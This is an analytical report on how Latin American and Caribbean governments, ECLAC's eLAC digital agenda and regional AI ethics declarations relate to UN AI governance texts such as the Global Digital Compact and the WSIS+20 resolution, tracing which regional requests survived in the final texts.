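# Latin America and the Caribbean in global AI governance: eLAC, the regional declarations and the UN processes

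## A regional digital agenda and its first steps on AI, 2003–2023

Global AI governance is the loose set of agreements, expert bodies and meetings through which governments try to agree on common rules for artificial intelligence, much of it under the United Nations. The 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean take part in it partly through regional texts. Their governments have shared a digital agenda called eLAC since 2005, and since 2023 their ministers have met at summits on the ethics of AI and signed declarations. None of these texts is binding. Much of their content comes from UN documents, though officials often present them as a way for the region to speak with one voice in global debates. Only a comparison of the texts can show whether the region shaped the global ones or copied them.

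The UN body behind eLAC is the Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish), one of the UN's five regional commissions, based in Santiago, Chile. Its staff publish studies and statistics, train officials and organise meetings of governments. Their publications do not commit any government. This matters here because ECLAC's staff make larger claims for eLAC than the governments do.

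### From a world summit to a regional agenda

eLAC grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit that met twice, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Its subject was the Internet of the time: who had access to it, what it could do for poor countries, and who should run it. AI was not yet an issue.

ECLAC's *Digital agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean*, the commission's own history of eLAC, starts with a declaration that governments approved in Florianópolis, Brazil, in July 2000. ECLAC writes that Internet governance and open-source software first entered the WSIS process with the Bávaro Declaration of 2003. Internet governance later became the hardest dispute of the Tunis phase. If ECLAC is right, this is an early case of the region adding a subject to the global agenda. But ECLAC has a stake in this history, and raising a subject first does not show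 that the region caused others to take it up.

In June 2005 the region's governments met in Rio de Janeiro to prepare for the WSIS meeting in Tunis. They signed the Rio Commitment and approved eLAC2007, a plan of action running to 2007. The plan was both the region's contribution to the summit and a way to carry out at home what the summit had called for. In a submission on twenty years of WSIS, ECLAC (2024) traced the Ministerial Conference, which adopts each agenda, to the preparations for the summit. It said that all the declarations and agendas since then recognise WSIS as the global framework for their work.

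Governments have renewed the agenda every two or three years, and the number in each name is the year it runs to. Alexander, in *Towards a New Regional Digital Agenda*, a presentation from ECLAC's Caribbean office, gives the sequence. (For 2015 the table follows ECLAC's history, since Alexander's slide repeats the name eLAC2015, apparently by mistake.)

| Year | Place | Agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Rio de Janeiro | eLAC2007 |
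| 2008 | San Salvador | eLAC2010 |
| 2010 | Lima | eLAC2015 |
| 2013 | Montevideo | Work plan for 2013–2015 |
| 2015 | Mexico City | eLAC2018 |
| 2018 | Cartagena de Indias | eLAC2020 |
| 2020 | Online, with Ecuador in the chair | eLAC2022 |
| 2022 | Montevideo | eLAC2024 |
| 2024 | Santiago | eLAC2026 |

### How the agenda works

Governments restated the rules of the follow-up mechanism when they adopted eLAC2026, and ECLAC's *Report of the Ninth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2025) reproduces those rules. The Ministerial Conference, the mechanism's highest body, adopts the agenda, judges how far countries have met the previous one, and can change the mechanism.

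Between conferences, a smaller group of countries, the Presiding Officers, supervises activities, approves working groups and draws up a programme of work. They may let companies, technical bodies and civil society groups attend as observers. The rules call for two countries from each of four subregions (the Andean countries, Central America and Mexico, the Southern Cone, and the Caribbean), but the 2024 conference elected only seven, with Chile as chair.

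Each government then names a focal point (an institution or a person). The focal point makes sure the country attends the preparatory meetings and the conference, and finds coordinators for the working groups. These groups take on specific tasks, mostly exchanges of experience and joint projects. ECLAC, as the technical secretariat, organises the meetings, writes the studies and maintains the indicators.

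Nothing in this chain can compel a government to act. The goals begin with verbs such as "promote", "foster" and "consider". The targets are regional averages, so no single country can miss one, and the rules contain no penalty.

One line in the Presiding Officers' mandate allows them, after consulting all members, to represent the agenda in other forums or international organisations, or to designate someone to do so. They can therefore present eLAC at a UN meeting, but nothing in their mandate or the rest of the mechanism gives them authority to negotiate a UN text for the region.

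Only states negotiate such texts. For a General Assembly resolution or a compact, the president of the Assembly usually appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, who circulate a draft. Delegations in New York propose changes, often line by line, and the co-facilitators issue new versions until one is ready for the Assembly to adopt, by consensus if possible and otherwise by vote. On economic and development questions, most developing countries first settle a common position in the Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc of more than 130 states, and the country chairing the group then speaks for all of them. Most Latin American and Caribbean states belong to the G77, but Mexico left after joining the OECD (the organisation of mostly rich economies) in 1994. Members sometimes speak for themselves as well. A Latin American idea becomes a G77 position only if the African and Asian members also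 accept it, and by then its origin is hard to trace.

The officials who agree on eLAC are also mostly not the ones who negotiate UN texts in New York. The list of participants in ECLAC's *Report of the Eighth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2023) shows that thirteen of the region's countries attended the 2022 meeting in Montevideo. Officials from digital, telecommunications or innovation bodies headed twelve of the delegations, and a diplomat headed Panama's. Several governments also sent foreign ministry staff.

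### Four routes to a global forum

The region's views reach global bodies in four ways, and they differ a great deal in weight.

ECLAC can make submissions, and its wording could reach the UN General Assembly, but only after passing through several stages. The 2024 paper on WSIS is a fair example. The head of ECLAC's unit for innovation and new technologies answered a questionnaire, under a disclaimer that the views were the contributor's own. The answers went into a report by the secretariat of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. That report was to inform a discussion in the commission, which would then report to the General Assembly through the Economic and Social Council.

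Governments can also issue joint declarations, which carry more authority because ministers sign them. A declaration's wording enters a UN negotiation only if a delegation proposes it.

Only national delegations and their blocs can change a UN text directly. They answer to their governments, and a government that signed a regional declaration under one president may instruct its ambassador differently under the next.

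The last route is through experts from the region whom the UN appoints to advisory panels in a personal capacity. They can shape a report's analysis, sometimes considerably, but they do not speak for their governments or eLAC.

ECLAC's briefing note *eLAC* (2026) describes the agenda's reach more generously, as a space from which countries can "project a coherent regional perspective into international debates" on AI. This is a reasonable hope, but the mechanism gives governments a place to compare positions before UN talks in New York or Geneva, and each government decides whether to act on what was discussed.

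### AI enters the agenda

AI was on the agenda by November 2020 at the latest. That month, meeting online during the pandemic, the Ministerial Conference adopted the *Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC2022)* (2020). One of its 39 goals, Goal 22, covers AI. In it, governments undertake to "consider the use of emerging technologies", especially AI and 5G mobile networks, taking into account ethics, impartiality, transparency, accountability, security, privacy and non-discrimination. An undertaking to "consider" is a very weak commitment, but the list of ethical factors is fairly complete and predates UNESCO's global text on AI ethics by a year.

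The next agenda, eLAC2024, treats AI more briefly. AI appears in Goal 13 of 31, on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, alongside the Internet of things (everyday devices that exchange data) and green technologies. A closing phrase about human rights and the ethical use of technology replaces the seven factors. None of the agenda's ten numerical targets concerns AI; they cover such things as 5G coverage, connection speeds and digital skills.

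Neither eLAC2024 nor the Montevideo Declaration, which ministers adopted alongside it in November 2022, refers to UNESCO's text on AI ethics. That text was a year old by then, and two UNESCO officials attended the conference, one of whom moderated a panel on innovation. Ministers did recall both phases of WSIS, the review due in 2025, the Secretary-General's road map for digital cooperation, and the proposal for a Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that member states had yet to negotiate. Global texts on AI ethics had almost no visible influence on eLAC through the end of 2022. The agenda also contained no regional position on AI that a delegation could have taken to the UN. The closest thing is Goal 30, on using regional dialogue and forums to promote the region's priorities, but it concerns Internet governance.

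ECLAC's head, José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, gave a more positive account in 2023 at the launch of the first Latin American AI index, which ranks the region's countries by how prepared they are for AI. In a release republished by eTrade for all, a partnership on electronic commerce, he said ECLAC had been working on data privacy and biased algorithms through eLAC. The agendas support the claim about privacy: several goals of eLAC2022 deal with data protection, and eLAC2024 includes it in its goal on cybersecurity. Neither agenda mentions biased algorithms by name. The closest reference is to impartiality and non-discrimination, in Goal 22 of eLAC2022.

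### UNESCO's Recommendation and its readiness assessments

The global text that did take hold in the region was the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the member states of UNESCO, the UN organisation for education, science and culture, adopted on 23 November 2021. It sets out values, principles and policy actions for AI systems from design to retirement. Countries implement it voluntarily, according to the OECD's entry on the *Declaración de Santiago* in a catalogue of AI policies. Inria Chile, the Chilean arm of a French research institute, gives the number of adopting countries as 193. Latin American and Caribbean governments were a minority of these, but because they took part, the Recommendation was never wholly foreign to the region. Chile was engaged early, and its undersecretary for science, Carolina Gainza, attended UNESCO's first global forum on AI ethics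 in Prague in December 2022.

UNESCO built two tools to help bring its voluntary text into national policy. One is an ethical impact assessment for judging a particular AI system. The other, which has mattered more in the region, is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which examines a whole country's laws and institutions, society and economy, schools and research, and infrastructure. A government carries out the assessment with UNESCO and local experts, and the result is a published report with recommendations. According to UNESCO, the work in Chile took about a year, and the results were meant to inform an update of the national AI policy. The methodology is probably the most concrete way for the global text to influence policy in the region, because officials use UNESCO's questions to review their own laws.

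It is less clear how many countries have completed the UNESCO assessment than how many have started it. *RAM Methodology*, an undated page from the Latin American AI index (ILIA), lists 14 Latin American countries as in the middle of the assessment and names Chile as the first to complete it. El Salvador's report was out by June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. Only these two completions are certain, but the real number is almost certainly higher because UNESCO began with Brazil at the same time as Chile.

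Fernández Polcuch and Lemaistre (2026), who direct UNESCO's offices in Montevideo and Havana, write in *Dar forma a una IA para las personas* that countries in the region have spent the past three years working together to adapt the Recommendation to their own realities and put it into practice. Their positions give them good reason to stress how widely governments use it. They also argue that the region is showing how the Global South can help define practical approaches to AI. They cite Uruguay, where companies and the government set up a business council on AI ethics, which the two describe as the first in the world. The council is a local initiative that supports the Recommendation, but it does not show that the region has changed the text.

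### The Santiago summit of October 2023

On 23 and 24 October 2023, Chile's science ministry brought together ministers and senior officials in Santiago for the region's first summit on AI ethics, with technical and financial support from UNESCO and from CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. The summit produced the Santiago AI ethics declaration (2023), which is separate from the eLAC Santiago Declaration that governments adopted in the same city a year later.

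InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists twenty signatories: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela. They are politically diverse and include all the region's big economies. Thirteen countries in the region did not sign, most of them in the Caribbean.

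The *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) of the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe has eight footnotes, which make the origins of its ideas unusually easy to trace. Six cite UN documents: resolutions of the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly, the UNESCO Recommendation (twice) and a report by the Secretary-General. The other two cite a declaration on AI and Latin America that researchers from the region had issued in Montevideo in March 2023.

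The ministers drew on UNESCO's Recommendation in the body of the text as well as in the footnotes. In paragraph 9 they listed the principles that should guide law and policy, including proportionality, privacy, human oversight and multi-stakeholder governance. These are the Recommendation's ten principles in their original order, with gender equality, accessibility and information security added among them. Ministers also promised to take the Recommendation and both of its assessment tools into account in their national strategies.

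Most of the material without a UN source came from the researchers. Ministers took from the Montevideo text the demand that people in the region take part in research and development, rather than merely supply raw data or cheap manual labelling. This demand is sharper than anything in paragraph 9, and the supplier role it objects to is the region's actual place in the AI industry.

In paragraph 2 of the declaration, ministers wrote that AI can help transform the region's development models, making them more productive, inclusive and sustainable, and that this requires reflection, strategic vision, regulation, and regional and multilateral coordination. ECLAC's release on the launch of the AI index, earlier in 2023, opens with almost the same sentence. The ministers evidently borrowed ECLAC's language, or both texts drew on a common draft. The passage has no footnote, and the declaration mentions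 neither ECLAC nor eLAC. The AI ethics summits began as a separate track, centred on science ministries, UNESCO and CAF.

Paragraph 14 bears most directly on global governance. In it, ministers warned that developing countries had been absent or poorly represented, in both their capacities and their priorities, in the bodies that coordinate and govern technology worldwide. A footnote credits this complaint, which reads like the region's own, to the UN Secretary-General's 2020 road map for digital cooperation. The paragraph refers to developing countries in general and gives no figures or examples from Latin America. The complaint may well be justified, but because its wording came from UN headquarters, it is evidence against the region's influence.

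Ministers directed most of their requests to their own governments. They agreed to start analysing whether they needed new laws on AI, weighing rules that apply before a system goes into use against the wish for a regional innovation industry. They also called for training, teachers equipped to deal with AI, monitoring of its effects on workers, more investment, better data, and sharing of computing capacity between countries. The text, signed by twenty governments, does not bind them to act together in global debates. It says only that countries "could benefit" from coordinated positions on the future of AI, with a view to autonomy in their own decisions. Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, had taken a stronger line, stressing the importance of the region coming together as a bloc in global discussions, according to InvestChile.

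The ministers approved a working group to prepare an intergovernmental council on AI for Latin America and the Caribbean, and placed the planned council within the framework of the UNESCO Recommendation. Each country was to name a focal point, and ministers would consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support the group for two years. They elected Chile to lead the working group and asked it to convene a first meeting in the first half of 2024.

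## The UN advisory body on AI and the Global Digital Compact, 2023–2024

On 26 October 2023, two days after the Santiago summit ended, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts to advise on international AI governance. It delivered its final report in September 2024. The same month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI at the UN.

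The region had few shared positions on AI to contribute to either text. Its digital agenda at the time, eLAC2024, mentioned AI in one goal, and the AI ethics summits had only just approved a working group. Most of the region's input to the UN came from individual experts, diplomats and civil society organisations.

### Four experts and one consultation

The Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Four came from Latin America and the Caribbean. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) gives their names and posts:

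- Estela Aranha, special adviser to Brazil's minister of justice
- Maria Vanina Martínez Posse, an Argentine researcher at an AI institute in Spain
- Craig Ramlal, a senior lecturer from Trinidad and Tobago who leads research on control systems at the University of the West Indies
- Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, chief of staff to a justice of Mexico's Supreme Court

All four sat as individuals. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* records that two held public posts and that Aranha had served on a commission of jurists on AI regulation in Brazil's Senate.

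*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, counted the countries that were party to seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, the G7 ministers' statement of 2023 and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 25 of 33 countries were party to none, compared with 48 of 54 in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, one of 23 in Eastern Europe and zero of 29 in the group of Western states. This count was the finding that diplomats from developing countries could use most readily.

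The choice of initiatives explains part of this result. The G7 and the G20 have fixed memberships, so most countries could not have joined their statements. The experts also left out purely regional texts and UNESCO's Recommendation, so signing the Santiago AI ethics declaration (2023) did not count. Their figure therefore measures absence from a set of mostly rich-country initiatives. Even so, it provided numerical support for the complaint in the Santiago declaration, which had previously lacked it.

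The experts consulted the Group of Latin American and Caribbean States, the region's caucus at the UN, on 21 May 2024. ECLAC's *The Caribbean and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an issue of its Caribbean office's magazine, summarises the discussion. States worried about a widening AI divide, the region's economic and technological dependence, and their inability to protect people and local firms from foreign corporations. They said the region needed its own framework for governing AI. They backed a public international fund to improve the region's opportunities and wanted sovereignty over the data it produces and exports.

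The same day, Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales (2024), a Latin American digital rights organisation, asked the experts to recommend human rights assessments before governments adopt AI systems, and bans on uses that cannot comply with human rights law, such as remote biometric recognition in public spaces. Venturini also argued that a global AI body should oversee development banks and aid agencies, because international cooperation had helped bring several of the region's most worrying systems into use, including facial recognition and predictive tools in welfare programmes. In written comments that March, Derechos Digitales had already criticised the experts' interim report for suggesting that technology could solve social and political problems by itself.

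None of the final report's seven recommendations provides for oversight of development banks or a ban on biometric recognition. The states got more of what they wanted, as two recommendations deal directly with capacity building, meaning the training, computing power, data and institutions that let a country develop, use and regulate AI itself. One proposes a network of UN-affiliated training centres that would teach public officials and give researchers access to computing power and data. The other proposes a global fund to pay for shared computing, data sets and testing tools, with public and private contributions in money or in kind. The experts described the fund's aim as putting "a floor under the AI divide" but did not promise access to the most advanced computing.

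The fund resembles what the region's states had asked for four months earlier, but this is weak evidence that their request led to it. Poor countries everywhere had the same interest, and the experts proposed a fund for the whole world. The experts also consulted widely. The annex to their report lists 47 consultations in 2024, three of them in Latin America and fifteen in Europe.

Not everyone from the region put computing power first. Ramlal told ECLAC's magazine that the Caribbean lacks the infrastructure for very large models and should not try to build them. He favoured smaller models, trained on Caribbean data, that could run in government data centres or on ordinary computers. He also observed that the Caribbean, unlike the African Union and the EU, had no common AI policy.

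### What the region asked of the Compact

Work on the Compact had started well before the Advisory Body met, and AI was not yet its main subject. *Global Digital Compact* (2023), the record of a consultation for the Americas in Mexico City in February 2023, covers one session on universal connectivity and two on digital inclusion. Martha Delgado, Mexico's undersecretary for multilateral affairs, said that universal and meaningful connectivity should be the Compact's core. An ECLAC official, Alejandro Patiño, spoke on one panel. Participants came closest to AI when they recommended that governments discuss automated systems for public services with society from the design stage and study their effects on human rights before using them.

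Civil society groups addressed AI more directly. Al Sur (2023), a consortium of eleven Latin American organisations, made the regulation of AI one of the four topics of its submission that April. Its most concrete requests were for judicial authorisation before any intrusion on privacy and a moratorium on surveillance tools, including biometric ones, that fail basic human rights criteria. It cited spyware that had targeted journalists and activists, the secrecy with which authorities had introduced facial recognition, and the region's history of dictatorship and armed conflict. Al Sur's *GDC Stakeholders Consultations* (2024), a statement to a UN hearing in March, again called for a Compact based on human rights.

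The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) supported decisions by consensus among governments, companies, technical experts and civil society in its *Inputs to the Global Digital Compact* (2023). The Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU) lists a submission to the Compact among the Caribbean's work on AI policy. Data Privacy Brasil (2023), a research association, prepared a speech for the UN session on AI in New York in May 2023 but did not get to deliver it. It published the speech instead and complained that the session had favoured governments, UN agencies and companies over human rights groups.

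In August 2024, while the Compact was still in draft, governments meeting in Cartagena, Colombia, signed a regional declaration on AI governance, AI industries and education. According to ECLAC's magazine, the signatories said that any international framework for AI must take account of the region's particular conditions, let its countries take part in design and implementation, and pay special attention to gaps in access, talent, data, infrastructure and regulatory capacity. This goes further than the Santiago AI ethics declaration (2023), which has mild wording on coordinated positions. But it came only about six weeks before the Compact was adopted. The Caribbean signatories were the Dominican Republic, Guyana, Suriname and Curaçao, which has no seat at the UN because it is part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands.

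Four of these requests can be set beside the two UN texts:

| Request from the region | Advisory Body's report | Global Digital Compact |
|---|---|---|
| A public international fund for AI (the region's states, May 2024) | A global fund with public and private contributions | A request that the Secretary-General propose voluntary financing options for AI capacity building |
| Sovereignty over data the region produces and exports (the region's states, May 2024) | A global framework for AI data that creates no new data rights | A working group on data governance |
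| A moratorium on surveillance tools that fail human rights criteria (Al Sur, April 2023) | Not among the seven recommendations | A commitment that surveillance laws will comply with international law |
| Participation in designing any global AI framework (Cartagena declaration, August 2024) | A policy dialogue open to all member states | A dialogue on AI, and a call for full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing ones |

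The requests that remained most intact were for money and representation, which African and Asian governments also wanted. Even these were weakened, as the fund became a list of financing options for governments to consider later. The moratorium, the request most rooted in Latin America's own history, was dropped.

The wording on developing countries probably reflects the influence of the wider bloc more than that of the region. The South Centre (2025), a Geneva-based think tank run by developing countries, finds that international cooperation is deeply embedded in the Compact. Another of its papers, *Global Digital Compact Charting a New Era in Digital Governance* (2025), reports that consensus was hard to reach and that considerable confusion remains about how the Compact fits with existing UN bodies.

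The Advisory Body has a better claim to have influenced the Compact. ECLAC's magazine lists the scientific panel and the global dialogue among the recommendations that governments adopted in the Compact. It also reports that they set up an office for digital cooperation in general, whereas the experts had wanted one for AI. Delegations were already discussing drafts when the final report came out, so the experts' influence must have come partly through their interim report of December 2023 and their briefings to member states. Ramlal said he was pleased that several recommendations had entered the Compact. Because the body had 39 members, it is impossible to establish how much he or the other three members from the region contributed to that result.

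### Divisions over the Pact for the Future

On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement on peace, development and UN reform. The adoption was by consensus, according to a timeline in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* slides, but minutes earlier three of the region's governments had declined to help clear the way for it.

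Russia had proposed a late amendment against UN interference in the domestic affairs of states, and African countries moved that the Assembly take no action on it. Nicaragua voted with Russia against that motion, while Bolivia and Cuba abstained. El Litoral, an Argentine newspaper, wrongly reported these positions as the result of a vote on the Pact itself, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. Because the procedural vote concerned Russia's amendment, it is not evidence of what any government thought of the AI provisions.

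Argentina went further, but only after the adoption, when its foreign minister, Diana Mondino, announced that the country was dissociating itself from the Pact. Chequeado's fact-check *Pact for the future* (2024) confirmed with the UN that all member states, including Argentina, had adopted the document, and explained that a country may then distance itself from all or part of it in its speech. Argentina's announcement had no immediate legal effect because the Pact is not binding. According to Argentina's Foreign Ministry, Mondino objected to many points in the Pact and its annexes. She said that the previous administration had begun the work in 2022, that the new government had found the negotiations well advanced, and that its proposals "were not always taken into account".

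Eleven months earlier, Argentina had signed the Santiago AI ethics declaration (2023), which favours multilateral coordination on AI. President Javier Milei took office in between, and the signature did not keep his government to that position.

### Montevideo, October 2024

The second AI ethics summit met in Montevideo in early October 2024, less than two weeks after the Compact's adoption. UNESCO and CAF organised it to follow up on the commitments made in Santiago. In the *Montevideo Declaration* (2024), officials reaffirmed an approach to AI based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and credited the Santiago summit with laying the foundations for ethical AI "with a special regional focus".

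The summit's more practical product was the *Regional IA Roadmap* (2024), which aims to strengthen technical and political discussion among the region's countries and to set priorities for the help they receive from UNESCO and CAF. The working group that ministers had approved in Santiago provides the framework. UNESCO, which wrote the global text, thus continued to advise on how to apply it.

The roadmap describes the countries as "moving forward towards regional positions in the field of AI ethics". This implies that in October 2024, after the Compact had been adopted, the region still had no common position on AI ethics, and so had none to use in the negotiations.

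### eLAC2026 and the Compact

ECLAC hosted the Ministerial Conference of eLAC, the older regional process, on 7 and 8 November 2024. ECLAC's official report lists 22 of the region's 33 countries as present, up from 13 in 2022, though its press release, *eLAC Begins a New Stage Centered on Concrete Actions and Projects* (2024), gives the figure as 23. Argentina, Nicaragua and Venezuela were among the absent. Any position agreed there would therefore have left out one of the region's largest economies and two governments that had openly objected to the Pact or to how the Assembly handled it.

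AI has a far larger place in ECLAC's *Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC2026)* (2024) than in its predecessor. Four of its 38 objectives concern AI directly:

- Objective 10 calls for ethical and responsible rules that protect rights and mitigate bias while leaving room for innovation.
- Objective 11 covers the use of AI in health, education, environmental protection and key industries.
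- Objective 12 covers research, education and training.
- Objective 13 covers participation in global, regional and national initiatives on AI.

Bias is now an explicit concern. Governments also want more processing power for AI (objective 3), shared AI models based on open standards (objective 15) and greater computing capacity "with a view to strengthening digital sovereignty" (objective 19). ECLAC uses "digital sovereignty" to mean a country's ability to make its own technology choices without depending on one supplier. The region's states had expressed a similar worry about dependence to the Advisory Body in May.

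Only objective 13 concerns work beyond the region, and it is modest. Governments commit to joining initiatives that "shape the development and use of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity", with an emphasis on talent, data, infrastructure and national strategies. They do not say what they would ask for at the UN or who would ask for it. The phrase "for the benefit of humanity" also appears in the title of the Compact's objective on AI. The phrase is too common to prove copying by itself, but the drafters clearly had the Compact in mind, since the agenda's opening paragraph describes its adoption and aims before turning to the region.

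Part of the agenda's reasoning comes from within the region. Its background section adopts ECLAC's diagnosis that the region suffers from three "development traps": low growth, high inequality, and weak institutions. Ministers repeated this diagnosis in the eLAC Santiago Declaration (2024), which they adopted the same day. The repetition clearly shows the secretariat's influence on the governments, but neither text shows that the diagnosis reached the UN processes in New York.

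In ECLAC's *Santiago Declaration* (2024), ministers "reaffirmed" the principles of the World Summit on the Information Society but only took note of the Compact. In UN drafting, "taking note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The ministers also recognised the region's joint efforts on the ethical use of AI, but did not name UNESCO or the AI ethics summits. None of the declaration's seven decisions directs governments to carry out the Compact or to prepare a common position for later UN talks.

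The speakers at the conference were more ambitious. Chile sent its foreign minister, Alberto van Klaveren, to a meeting that digital and telecommunications officials usually dominate. ECLAC's *Latin American and Caribbean Countries Advocated for Deepening Regional Cooperation* quotes him as saying that such gatherings let the region discuss the Compact's scope and explore how to implement it through eLAC2026. He thought this would give the region's vision "an effective impact on the development of global technological governance". Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and a member of the Advisory Body, spoke by video link. According to ECLAC's report, he argued that all countries must take part in decisions about AI, and that the least developed ones must not end up as "mere followers and consumers". Haiti, the region's only least developed country under the UN's classification,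 did not attend.

Van Klaveren's argument goes from a global text to a regional programme, then from that programme back to global governance. The first step was realistic because governments adopted eLAC2026 almost seven weeks after agreeing the Compact in New York, so they could use eLAC2026 to carry out the Compact, though not to shape its text. For the second step, Chile, which now chaired eLAC, would have to persuade other governments to bring shared proposals to a negotiation that was still open.

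## The World Summit review and UNESCO's ethics forum, 2025

The twenty-year review of WSIS gave the region its next chance to influence a UN text. ECLAC and the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development held a regional consultation on 5 December 2024, four weeks after ministers adopted eLAC2026. The Commission completed its report on twenty years of WSIS in April 2025, and governments later named it among the work their resolution builds on.

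Two ambassadors, Suela Janina of Albania and Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya, led the negotiations as co-facilitators. On 20 June 2025 they published the *WSIS+20 Review Elements Paper* (2025), which set out topics and invited comments. A first full text, the "zero draft", followed in August, with revisions on 7 November and 3 December. The General Assembly adopted the final text on 17 December as resolution 80/173. The versions and many of the comments on them are public, so readers can trace a request from the region from submission to resolution.

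### ECLAC's three requests

Jorge Alejandro Patiño Cordova, an economic affairs officer at ECLAC, completed its questionnaire response to the elements paper. He presented eLAC as one of the summit's most significant achievements. He wanted the UN to institutionalise the role of its regional commissions in the WSIS framework, add a paragraph on regional cooperation, and cover inclusive governance of emerging technologies such as AI.

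The request about the commissions did well at first. In a joint paper on their roles and mandates, all five UN regional commissions had asked governments to reaffirm the commissions' mandates for following up WSIS, give them a part in carrying out the Global Digital Compact, and call for "adequate resources" so that they could expand technical assistance, training and partnerships. All of this went into paragraph 124 of the zero draft, which the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, circulated to one of its working groups. The wording is so close that the co-facilitators almost certainly worked from the commissions' paper.

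Most of the gain had been lost by November. In the first revision of the *Outcome document* (2025), the co-facilitators removed the role in the Compact, the task of reviewing progress in each region, and the zero draft's call for money so that the commissions could do more. The revision simply called on the commissions to do more, and that wording survived as paragraph 108 of the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025).

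The commissions did gain from paragraph 53, where governments commend their work and ask them to share experience and help develop policy guidance, technical assistance and training. In the zero draft, the request for policy advice and training was addressed only to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development and the UN agencies that follow up individual WSIS topics.

It is not clear who wanted the money removed. In a marked-up copy of the *Zero Draft* (2025), the G77 added nothing to paragraph 124, although it proposed extra language on finance in many other places. The most likely explanation is caution about the UN budget. The co-facilitators were also shortening the whole text, from 148 paragraphs to 125.

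The resolution does not include the paragraph on regional cooperation that ECLAC proposed. Patiño Cordova had drafted it in full, calling such cooperation "a fundamental enabler" of digital transformation and crediting it with bringing national regulations closer together, supporting cross-border infrastructure, and allowing joint responses on cybersecurity, data governance and the ethical use of new technologies. The paragraph would have been the natural place for eLAC, which the resolution does not mention. The zero draft has no such paragraph in its sections on finance or the policy environment, where it would have fitted, and the first revision has none anywhere. The nearest equivalent in the resolution is a phrase in paragraph 50 supporting "international, regional and national efforts" to create good conditions for digital transformation.

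The request on AI was too general for its influence to be traced, since the elements paper already called for developing countries to participate fully in AI governance. In their joint comments on that paper, the UN Regional Commissions (2025) were more specific, asking for a mandate to help countries set "AI governance modalities specific to their regions" and for indicators of how far people and businesses use AI. Governments included neither in the resolution, and its AI section gives the commissions no role.

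Even paragraph 108 is weak evidence of ECLAC's own influence. The five commissions lobbied together, so comparing texts cannot separate ECLAC's contribution from that of its counterparts in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Arab region. The commissions also cited Assembly resolutions going back to 2015 as the basis for their mandates, so governments may have reaffirmed those mandates largely out of habit.

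### Artificial intelligence in the resolution

The co-facilitators' elements paper had described a "global governance deficit" on AI and noted concern that a few countries dominated research and development. In the Santiago AI ethics declaration (2023), ministers had complained that developing countries were absent from the bodies that govern technology. Neither point appeared in the AI section of the zero draft. A broader version remains in the resolution's digital economy section, where governments recognise the need to tackle "concentrations of technological capacity and market power".

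The AI section, paragraphs 84 to 87, is mostly about capacity building. Governments encourage partnerships that would provide training and wider access to open AI models, data and computing power. They ask the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to map existing UN programmes and to identify and address gaps, partly through a fellowship for government officials. The working group was to report to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026. Governments also note the Compact's approaches to AI and the creation of the Scientific Panel, and welcome the Global Dialogue.

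These commitments became weaker as the drafts went on:

| Subject | Zero draft, August | First revision, 7 November | Second revision, 3 December | Resolution, 17 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Compact's approach to AI | Reaffirmed | Reaffirmed | Reaffirmed | Noted |
| Fellowship for officials | Secretary-General to launch it | Secretary-General to launch it | Inter-agency group to launch it | One way for the inter-agency group to fill gaps |
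| AI research | A programme focused on developing countries | The same, linked to the Scientific Panel | A research fellowship | Research programmes, as another way to fill gaps |
| Scientific Panel | Welcomed, "with balanced geographic representation" | Welcomed, without that phrase | Welcomed, without that phrase | Noted, without that phrase |
| Secretary-General's report on financing AI capacity building | Not mentioned | Noted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

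The elements paper had mentioned capacity development for civil servants and regulators but not a fellowship, so the co-facilitators introduced the fellowship in the zero draft. Nothing in ECLAC's submission or the commissions' papers suggests that the idea came from those bodies.

Switzerland (2025) supported the aim but opposed a new UN structure because the draft provided no new money for one. It preferred working through established organisations such as DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats and officials in digital policy. It also asked which UN body would run the research programme and how the programme would differ from the Scientific Panel.

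The United States (2025) went further and reserved its position on every paragraph about AI, withholding agreement while talks continued. It did the same throughout the section on Internet governance, so its reservation does not show that it objected to the fellowship in particular.

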